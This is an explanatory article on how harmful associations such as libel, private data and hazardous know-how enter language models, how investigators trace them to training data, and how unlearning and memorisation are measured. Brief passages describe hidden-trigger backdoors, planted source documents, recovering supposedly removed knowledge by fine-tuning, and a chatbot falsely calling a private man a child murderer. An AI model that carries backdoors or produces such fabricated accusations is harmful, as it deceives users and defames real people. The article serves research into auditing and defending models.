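# How harmful associations enter and leave large language models

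## What a harmful association is and how a model learns one

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A harmful association is a learned link in the model that makes a harmful continuation more likely when a particular cue appears in the text. The cue can be a name, a question, a group of people or an odd string of characters. The continuation can be an accusation, a home address, an insult or a laboratory protocol. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) lists privacy law, copyright disputes, biased reasoning, toxic replies and hidden triggers among the reasons people want to remove such links.

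In this example, a model's training data never contained the name of an invented person, Marta Velden. Someone then trains the model a little further on a few sentences that call her a thief. The made-up numbers below show how the model's next-token predictions could change.

| Next token | "Marta Velden is a", before | "Marta Velden is a", after | "Anna Kessler is a", after |
|---|---|---|---|
| writer | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.120 |
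| teacher | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| thief | 0.001 | 0.620 | 0.004 |
| all others | 0.779 | 0.290 | 0.776 |

The probability of "thief" after Velden's name has risen from 0.001 to 0.62, while its probability after Kessler's has barely changed. If it had risen after every name, the model would have become more likely to make accusations in general, which is a different fault. Even a probability of 0.02 would matter, because a service that completed the sentence a million times would make the accusation about 20,000 times.

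A table in *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) shows how next-token probabilities change as a model loses an association rather than learns one. The researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.2241 to 0.0764 after 80 steps of training and to 0.0000 after 120, while that of the generic token "the" rose from 0.0859 to 0.5735. They wanted to remove the link between Harry Potter and magic but keep the name and the word.

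### How training makes the link

A model computes its probabilities from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The procedure is simple. The training program feeds in the start of a passage, reads off the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that probability higher. The quantity it pushes down is the loss, which for a passage of $n$ tokens is

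$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

In the Velden table, the loss on the token "thief" falls from 6.9 to about 0.5. Training lowers the loss on a libel just as it does on a fact, because nothing in the procedure checks whether the sentence is true, fair or safe to repeat.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge text collection, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning trains that model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Eldan and Russinovich report that pretraining Meta's Llama2-7b, the model they used, took more than 184,000 hours of GPU time, while their attempt to remove Harry Potter from it took about one. Because pretraining takes so much computation, the obvious fix of deleting the offending text and training again from the beginning is seldom practical.

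A short fine-tuning run can still teach a model many links. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with five passes over 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. Its score rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that an answer contains all the wording of the correct one. Links learned in fine-tuning and links learned in pretraining may differ in how easily they can be removed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found signs that removal looks more robust when tested on freshly fine-tuned facts than on facts from pretraining.

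A model first turns each incoming token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same for that token in every text. The model's layers then transform these lists one after another, and the intermediate results, called activations, depend on the whole text so far. A link such as the one from Potter to magic is not stored only in the name's embedding. Eldan and Russinovich considered giving "Harry" the embedding of a generic name like "Jon" but rejected the idea, since a user could make the same swap in the prompt and translate the answer back. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that removal is difficult mainly because training spreads knowledge over millions or billions of weights and entangles it with everything else stored in them.

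Who can access a model's weights matters as much as what the weights contain. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own computer. Other models run on a provider's servers, and users reach them through an interface that mostly takes and returns text. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) point out in *Soft Prompt Threats* that an attacker with an open model has complete access to its weights and activations, and can therefore feed it numbers that don't correspond to any words. A provider can also filter what goes into and out of its model, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filter out. The distinction between open and hosted models isn't absolute, because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which changes its weights without the customer seeing them.

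### Four kinds of link

Harmful associations differ in what they connect, and a remedy that suits one can be useless for another.

A model often learns to link a person to a private or false fact from only a few documents. Maini and colleagues are hopeful that a model can lose facts about a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article without wider damage, but they doubt that it is even meaningful for a model to forget a former president or a pop star. Deletion is the natural remedy for a private fact. A false one may also need a correction, because the model will still produce something after the name. It is also worth checking that the fact is in the weights, because editing them does not remove it from the prompt or from a document store that the model searches. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes secrets in these three places.

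Dangerous know-how does harm when the model's answer is correct and useful. The model learns it from many texts, most of them harmless on their own, and it overlaps with knowledge that doctors and security defenders need. When Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed hazardous biology and hacking knowledge from a model in *The WMDP Benchmark*, its scores on introductory virology and computer security also dropped sharply. The remedy therefore has to cover a whole subject and, unlike removing a home address, it raises the question of who should still have access to the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the reduced model and approved researchers the full one.

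Contempt for a group is a different problem because the model should still be able to discuss the group, including the history of prejudice against it. The model should also still be able to discuss a character that the training text ties to misconduct, whether a fictional villain or the stock figure of the scheming AI assistant. Unlearning has to change a tendency across countless prompts, and there may be no particular fact to delete. Maini and colleagues call this kind of change behaviour-level unlearning and leave it out of their benchmark, treating it as a matter for the separate field that trains models to act on human values.

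A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the prompt. The investigator usually does not know the trigger, so ordinary questions do not reveal the behaviour. Further training on good examples may leave the behaviour unchanged if none of them contains the trigger. The investigator therefore has to start by searching for the trigger or for the poisoned documents the model learned it from.

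### Three standards for saying that a link is gone

The weakest claim, the output standard, is that the model no longer produces the harmful continuation. This is easy to check, but a model can pass by accident if it refuses to answer or produces gibberish. The result also depends on which outputs someone reads. Yu and colleagues tested models working as agents, which search files and call other programs before they answer. In one case, a filter removed an invented man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date remained word for word in the search result the agent had fetched. For secrets in the prompt or the document store, the agents leaked on 22 to 86% of queries where two established benchmarks would have reported no leak.

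The retraining standard is stricter, requiring the model to behave like one that never trained on the material. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines exact unlearning as equality between the distributions of these two models. A model can fail this standard if unlearning removes too much. A model that never trained on text about Marta Velden still gives "thief" its ordinary probability of one in a thousand, so a model that gives it zero, or whose output breaks down at her name, shows signs of having been altered. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measures the distance from the retrained model on the invented authors, where 0 means identical predictions. Two common methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text ended up 0.7 to 1.2 away, while methods that aim to restore the earlier predictions came within about 0.1.

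The retraining standard has two practical problems. Building the retrained copy of a large commercial model is too expensive, so the comparison is mostly limited to small experiments. The copy may also still contain the harmful association if the list of excluded documents is incomplete. If a second newspaper also called Velden a thief and nobody noticed, the retrained model will make the accusation too, and so will any model that matches it perfectly.

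The weights standard is the strictest in another direction: the weights should no longer carry the information in any form. Deeb and Roger explain it with the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949, and the training data had said so. After successful removal, the weights should look no different in any predictable way. (This works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.)

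The same example shows how a model can meet the output standard and fail the weights standard. Suppose a developer trains a model until it stops giving the right year for the WHO and for a few hundred other events. The model now fails every direct question, so the removal looks complete. An auditor then fine-tunes the model on the correct years of the other events, which give no hint about the WHO, and asks about the WHO again. If the model answers 1948, the year must have come from the weights. Deeb and Roger ran this kind of experiment on several sets of facts from pretraining, and the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they had before the removal.

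Two years of newer methods have changed little. Yu and colleagues tested twenty published methods on secrets stored in model weights, and none demonstrably removed them. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a method that slows the return of hazardous knowledge under further training, but describes the result as resistance to recovery, not deletion. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers apply the word "unlearning" far too widely, including to refusals and output filters.

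Ren and colleagues think that suppression, which leaves information in the model but makes it hard to reach, may be good enough for many commercial services, while a legal duty to erase personal data may require actual removal. That seems right for a model that stays on its provider's servers, if the tests were adversarial enough. For an open-weight model, the output standard gives little assurance, because anyone can do what the auditor did.

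### Forget sets, retain sets and the public tests

Researchers who work on removal start by dividing the data into a forget set, which holds the text or facts the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds what it should keep. They need both because a model can also forget the target material by losing its abilities in general. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) further splits the retain set into near neighbours of the forgotten material and general knowledge. The near neighbours are harder to preserve. When Maini and colleagues trained a model to forget some of their invented authors, its answers about the remaining invented authors suffered most, those about real authors less, and those about world facts hardly at all.

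WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), created by Li and colleagues, is one of three public test sets that recur in this research. The final version described in *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself do harm, so Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. To check that these questions were a good proxy, they kept back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but a high score does not prove that it is dangerous, since it may hold the pieces and be unable to put them together.

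Each WMDP question has four options, so a model with no knowledge scores about 25%, which is the baseline for interpreting every WMDP result. An early version of the removal method by Li and colleagues took the open-weight model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. If a model answers correctly whenever it has the knowledge and otherwise picks evenly among the options, those scores imply that it had the knowledge for about 54% of the questions before removal and 6% after. Luck affects scores more when there are fewer questions. On 157 questions, the size of the groups that Deeb and Roger used, a model with no knowledge can score from about 18% to 32%. A score far below 25% on a large set is suspicious, because a model needs some trace of the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

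TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in (historical fiction). Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, called the forget set. Because these authors appear nowhere else, the researchers know every source of every fact and can use little compute to train a second model that never saw the forget set. TOFU is therefore one of the few settings where they can apply the retraining standard directly. Its score compares how strongly each model favours wrong answers over a reworded right one, and a statistical test then checks whether the two models can be distinguished. The test could still distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one for all four methods that Maini and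 colleagues tried on the smallest forget set. This control makes TOFU less realistic, given what Deeb and Roger found about freshly fine-tuned facts.

Researchers have tested for Harry Potter knowledge in more than one way. Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 passages to continue and inspected its next-token probabilities on 30 prompts, and they released their altered model for others to attack. Schwinn and colleagues then wrote 55 questions with short answers and counted a success when the right keyword appeared. Because these questions offer no options to choose from, a guess is almost never right, and a single correct answer is stronger evidence than it would be on a multiple-choice test. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. For example, the altered model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They suspect that their forget set, built around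 the books, missed other material about that world in the original training data.

That leak is a good reason to do the work in a certain order. The developer first traces the association to its sources, because a forget set with gaps spoils every later step. The developer then measures how strongly the model has learned the material and how readily it reproduces it. After that, the developer can keep the sources out of the next model's training data. For the model already in use, prompts and filters can limit the damage, and unlearning can change the weights. Testing comes last, and the tester should have at least as much access to the model as the people the developer is worried about.

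## Tracing an association to its sources in the training data

Before looking for the source of a harmful association, the investigator has to write down exactly what it is. This specification includes the cue, the harmful continuation, paraphrases of both, and the related facts the model must retain. The example below is for Marta Velden, whose name and biography are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
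| Cue | "Marta Velden", in a new conversation with no earlier messages |
| Harmful continuation | Any claim that she stole something |
| Other forms of the cue | "M. Velden"; "Velden, the chemistry teacher"; "Who took the money from Lindenhof School?"; the same in German |
| Other forms of the continuation | "embezzled", "emptied the school's account", "has a conviction for theft" |
| Facts that must survive | Velden teaches chemistry at Lindenhof; someone stole money from the school in 2019; a court convicted the bookkeeper |
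| Comparison | Anna Kessler, a name with no link to the theft |

The model might answer the question about the missing money with Velden's name even though the question doesn't contain it, much as the altered Harry Potter model still produced "Hogwarts". The search for documents to delete can also catch facts that the model should keep. Someone who deleted every document containing both "Velden" and "theft" would also delete the report of the bookkeeper's conviction, which clears Velden.

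### Searching an open corpus

The simplest method is to search the training data for the name. Reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index in advance. A classic index, the suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All occurrences of "Marta Velden" are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

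A full suffix array is several times the size of the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, kept only one entry in 32 and a compressed, rearranged copy of the text from which the program can work out the rest. Their index is 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including two open training corpora (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and three early-2025 releases of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's web archive that many training sets draw on. Counting a short string takes at most 0.4 seconds, and anyone can run a search through a public web page.

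String search finds only exact matches, so the investigator has to try every form of the cue in the specification. The search will still miss an article that mentions "the chemistry teacher" and never names her. A bigger problem is that most commercial developers don't publish their training data. An outsider can search Common Crawl instead, but a hit there shows only that a crawler collected the page, not that a particular developer trained on it.

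Even the developer may be unable to search the training data by person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from someone who had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index of data by individual. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the person. OpenAI did not find this person's email address, and it promised to filter their verified details out of future training runs. A filter like that would not remove a libel that identifies the person only by name.

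### Matching a model's answer to its training text

String search starts from the cue, while OLMoTrace starts from what the model wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works on the open OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, whose largest version trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. The program finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
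2. It keeps the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure how unusual a stretch is, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of its tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer, using a standard keyword score called BM25.

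The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. It requires the complete training data but not the model's weights. For most commercial models, only the developer has that data.

OLMoTrace misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method. The same problem would probably arise when a model paraphrases a newspaper's accusation.

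It can also turn up text that has nothing to do with the cause. If a model writes that Velden "was sentenced to three years in prison", the phrase will match reports about many other people. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer, or even as evidence for the answer.

### Estimating influence

Influence functions address the causal question more directly: how would the model's predictions change if one training text had been missing? Training the model again without each text in turn would answer this, but at an impossible cost. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula:

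$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training text, $z'$ is the output under investigation, such as "Marta Velden is a thief", and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the loss on a text responds to a small change in each weight. The Hessian $H$ measures how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. If we ignore $H$, the formula measures whether a training step on the old article would also make the accusation more likely. A high score means the model would probably predict the accusation less well if it had been trained without that article.

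The investigator can make the result more specific by using the comparison in the specification. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a text's influence on a contrasting sentence from its influence on the target sentence. Subtracting the score for "Anna Kessler is a thief" should lower the ranking of texts that are merely about thieves. The target can also be broader than one sentence. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any measure of behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the summed loss on a set of test texts, so one score could cover every paraphrase.

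The method needs the weights, the training data and a lot of computation. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with small models and still scored only a sample of about five million sentences. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Removing one text at a time can also hide the effect of a group. If ten newspapers repeated the libel, leaving out one would change very little, so each could get a low score.

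Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores identify the texts a model learned from. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences containing a certain fact or grammatical pattern. When only the first model learned the fact or pattern, they knew it came from those sentences and could check whether the sentences had high influence scores. On average, the high-scoring texts were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. In earlier work they review, documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases for models with 7 and 35 billion weights.

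*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports an influence method for a model with 8 billion weights that beat earlier influence methods. But BM25, a plain keyword search method, was still better at finding documents that state a given fact. That task is partly different from finding the documents that influenced an answer, because a document can influence an answer without stating it. It seems sensible to start with keywords and then use influence scores to look for sources that don't mention the name.

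*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. This is a concern when a developer investigates a complaint against itself. Some protection comes from a controlled test like the one by Sindlinger and colleagues, which involves training a small model with and without the suspected documents to see whether the accusation disappears. The result may not carry over fully to a large model, but it is better evidence than a ranking.

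### What audits of large corpora have found

Tracing examines one association at a time, while an audit measures how much sensitive material a corpus contains. Developers can use that measurement to estimate how often they will find such material.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, drawn from Common Crawl. It is mainly used to train models that link images and text, but it shows what a web crawl picks up. The researchers downloaded a random 12.8 million samples, or 0.1% of the total. They extracted the text inside the images with software, then ran a detector for personal information on that text and the captions. Because the detector often flagged random digits as account numbers, they checked the flagged samples by hand in each category they studied and counted only those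 they could confirm.

The images showed credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates, some of them belonging to children. Captions gave people's full names along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's name and condition.

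A keyword search of the sample produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of these to real people by finding an online profile or news article that shared at least three details with the document. Multiplying by 1,000 to scale up from the sample gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole collection, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error. This estimate is low because the keywords missed some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

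CommonPool's makers had tried to protect privacy by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and confirmed that 854 contained human faces the original tool had missed entirely. That implies 100 to 119 million such images in the full collection, although most of the faces were small.

Audits of text show similar problems. For *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (2025), Joe Leon of Truffle Security scanned 400 terabytes of Common Crawl from December 2024. He found 11,908 working passwords and access keys across 2.76 million pages. One key appeared 57,029 times. The title overstates the finding, because Leon searched the raw crawl, not DeepSeek's training set, which may have left out many of those pages. The count excludes expired keys and any that the scanner could not verify.

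In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile for contact details and checked 1,750 of the results by hand. After correcting for errors, they estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses and 4.4 million IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They expect only about 278,000 of the nearly 1.3 million apparent US and Canadian phone numbers to be real, so a filter that deleted every phone number match would mostly delete other strings of digits. One model trained on the Pile reproduced some of the confirmed details exactly.

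Names tied to sensitive facts are harder to find because they have no fixed format. Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts and found people's names in 1.06 million. Two small language models and then a larger one narrowed these down to 1,216 texts that appeared to link a person to a fact specially protected by Japanese law. They included 377 medical histories, 316 disabilities, 143 criminal proceedings and 76 criminal records. That is about one text in 2,100. If the full corpus of 184 million texts has the same rate, it contains about 86,000 such texts.

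Minamoto and colleagues then trained faster classifiers to do the filtering. The best one scored above 95% on their prepared data, but on the wider corpus only about half of the texts it flagged tied a person to a sensitive fact. Most of the others only discussed a sensitive subject, such as medical care or welfare for disabled people. A developer who deleted every text this classifier flagged would lose a lot of harmless writing about illness and disability.

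There is less evidence on medical records. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which describes the training of a medical model, acknowledges that its web sources may contain protected health information but gives no count. Hong and colleagues recount that someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image collection. One of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

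Common cleaning steps leave much of this material in place. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that the makers of FineWeb-2, a popular web corpus, mask email and public IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain. Cleaning a dataset also does not change the copies already in circulation. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines scanned tobacco-company documents that became public through lawsuits and contain Social Security numbers and home addresses. People have widely downloaded and mirrored these collections as training data.

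### The Holmen complaint

All of these methods assume that there is a source to find. A complaint about ChatGPT shows why that assumption can fail.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer was right that he had three sons, it correctly implied that his home town was Trondheim, and the age gap it gave between the boys was close to the real one.

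noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed the complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had broken the duty under European law to keep personal data accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it suggested a fine. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the organisation adds that OpenAI had said in an earlier case that it could not correct false data, only block it on certain prompts. noyb fears that the false story could remain inside the system in the same way.

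OpenAI first sent Holmen a template reply. It later told reporters that it was reviewing the complaint, which concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that web search had since made the product more accurate. noyb accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* dates the question to August 2024 and reports noyb's concession that Holmen had made other searches that day, including one for his brother's name, which could have influenced the answer.

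*ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that The Decoder could not reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. This is weak evidence about the August 2024 version, because OpenAI had already changed the model. But noyb has published only a screenshot of the answer, not the whole conversation. It told The Decoder that other accounts could reproduce the answer, but shared no evidence. In November 2026, noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending, with the Irish regulator now leading the case.

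noyb also searched newspaper archives and found nothing that connected Holmen's name with a murder. The archives are not OpenAI's training data, so a source could still exist. But the model doesn't need one. It has to put something after "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is", even if it knows almost nothing about him, and when private people appear in the news it is often because of a crime or a tragedy. The model may have filled in a familiar kind of story with a few details from its training data, from earlier messages or by luck. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a related finding by Christoph and colleagues (2025), whose models recalled some true facts without any matching co-occurrence in the training data. Christoph and colleagues put this down to the models' prior leanings towards certain answers and to transfer from related facts. The same processes could presumably produce false facts.

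If the accusation has no source document, deleting data cannot prevent it. A filter for pages linking Holmen to murder would have nothing to remove, and the next model could generate the same story. Deleting the true pages about him might make the problem worse, because the model would have less information about him.

Even when an association has a source, deleting that source may be a mistake. The Decoder contrasts Holmen with Martin Bernklau, a court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot presented as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about. The error was in how the system connected his name with the events, and deleting his articles would have removed accurate reporting.

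### Choosing between filtering, unlearning and a limit at the prompt

The investigator should first repeat the question many times in new conversations, with web search off, and then ask it about the comparison name and several invented names. The investigator can then use the results, together with the search for sources, to choose a remedy.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The accusation appears only after certain earlier messages or search results | A limit at the prompt, or a correction to the document store |
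| The model makes similar accusations against invented people | A limit at the prompt, such as declining or looking the person up; removing one name will not help |
| The accusation follows this name in particular, and false source documents exist | Filtering of those documents and their copies before the next training run; unlearning for the current model |
| The accusation follows this name in particular, but no false source turns up | Unlearning, using the model's own false answers as the forget set; filtering has nothing to remove |
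| Sensitive documents exist, but the current model shows no sign of having learned them | Filtering before the next training run |

A limit at the prompt is also a reasonable stopgap when a case calls for unlearning, as long as the model stays on its provider's servers. If the source documents look deliberately planted, the investigator should search for more before filtering, since there may be others. Passwords and access keys are an exception to this scheme because their owners can cancel them. Truffle Security worked with the affected services to revoke or replace several thousand of the keys it had found, which makes any copy of those keys in a model useless.

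The public evidence isn't enough to tell which row fits Holmen. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the August 2024 model with and without his earlier messages, and ask it about other Norwegians who have never been in the news.

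## Measuring what a model has memorised

A sensitive document in the training data matters only if the model learned something from it. The standard way to check is to give the model the start of a training passage and compare its continuation with the real text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues ran this test on open models trained on the Pile in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). In the most common version, the tester supplies 50 tokens (the prefix) and checks whether the model produces the next 50 (the suffix).

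A model has memorised a passage if its weights store that particular text, so that it can reproduce the wording exactly or almost exactly. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. An extraction test detects memorisation only when extraction succeeds, so it can miss much of what the model has memorised.

### Verbatim, near-verbatim and probabilistic extraction

Verbatim extraction requires every token of the suffix to match. Near-verbatim extraction allows a few differences, which testers usually measure by counting the tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Exact matching is easy to defeat, and putting two spaces between words would be enough. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) describes work by Ippolito and colleagues, who got memorised text past an exact-match check by restyling the model's output.

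Testers often run the model only once per passage and use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this can miss memorised text. In one example, the model got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right but ranked the correct next token second, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the rest of the output diverged from the suffix. When the model instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance, or about one in six, of producing the whole suffix.

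Hayes and colleagues therefore define probabilistic extraction. A passage counts as extractable if the model produces it at least once in $n$ tries with probability at least $p$. If each try succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose the chance $q$ that a model produces the passage on any one try is 1%. The probability that 100 tries all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the chance of seeing the passage at least once is about 63%. A 50% chance takes about 69 tries, because $\log 0.5 / \log 0.99 \approx 69$, and a 95% chance takes 299. This calculation assumes the tries are independent, such as separate new conversations.

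A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate $q$ without running all those tries. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the real suffix, and one pass over the text yields all of them. For example, if the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 91.2%, then $q = 0.912^{50}$, or about 1%.

The measured amount of memorisation depends heavily on the extraction method. Of 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the open model Pythia 2.8B, while the probabilistic method, which samples repeatedly, extracted up to 9.04% with enough tries. The method can also change which of two models looks safer. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

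Hayes and colleagues leave the values of $n$ and $p$ open because these should depend on the harm. One correct credit card number in a thousand tries may be enough for a thief, who can check each number elsewhere, whereas a stock phrase that appears equally rarely does no harm.

### Ruling out predictable text

A model can also produce training text that it never memorised, because the text is easy to predict. This becomes less plausible as the match gets longer. Cooper (2026) reports in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorisation.

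A better safeguard is to run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage whose text had been in the training data after all.

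The prompt can also reveal the answer. In the extreme case, a chatbot is asked to repeat a sentence, which it can do equally well for text it never saw in training. A current dispute is about a subtler version of this problem. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books, then gave them plot summaries of other books and sampled 100 completions per excerpt. They reported that the completions covered up to 85–90% of the words in a book.

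Cooper objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words, and that the summaries followed the book's order and often contained its exact phrases. For a book of 300 excerpts, the method also generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which are hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction. Cooper's criticism seems right. The researchers reported no control for chance matches, which they could have estimated by running the same procedure on books published after the models' training.

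The length requirement is hard to meet for harmful associations, because a statement like "Marta Velden is a thief" is only a few tokens long. A short match can still be evidence if the model gives it a much higher probability than comparable text it wasn't trained on. To keep false alarms rare, Cooper and colleagues had to require a probability above 0.95 for a 10-token suffix, compared with about 0.000009 for a 50-token one. The investigator's comparison with invented names should therefore use the probability of "thief", because a single completed sentence is weak evidence.

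### What raises memorisation

It is hard to tell whether a model memorised a passage from ordinary training data because the passage appeared many times or because it is simple. To separate these causes, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted known text into the training data. They trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Some of the models were also trained on book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. They chose how often to insert each text at random, so they could attribute differences in memorisation to the number of copies.

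One test measures whether a model's loss can distinguish biographies inserted into its training data from similar ones that were left out. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen inserted biography has a lower loss than a randomly chosen one that was left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies of the biography | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
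|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This test detects almost no trace of a single copy, but in the larger model it easily detects 16 copies among 500 billion tokens. The scores measure detection, which is easier than getting the model to reproduce a biography.

The table also shows the effect of model size. Carlini and colleagues found the same effect on extraction in the GPT-Neo models, where a tenfold increase in size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, they also tested GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. These rates are high because the sample deliberately favoured repeated text.

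How strongly a model memorises a text depends on how often the text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues found weaker memorisation after training on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, with the same number of copies in each. They recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus, which works if the added text contains no more copies. A developer can't assume that when the added text comes from the same web.

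When a text appears in training also affects how much of it a model memorises. Wei and colleagues inserted the text during only part of the training of a set of models with 1 billion weights. Text inserted entirely in the first quarter was not memorised by the finished model, while text inserted in the last quarter was memorised more than the same text spread over the whole run. They suggest placing sensitive data early in training. This could help with material that a developer suspects but can't identify well enough to delete, though it's uncertain whether models hundreds of times larger forget as readily.

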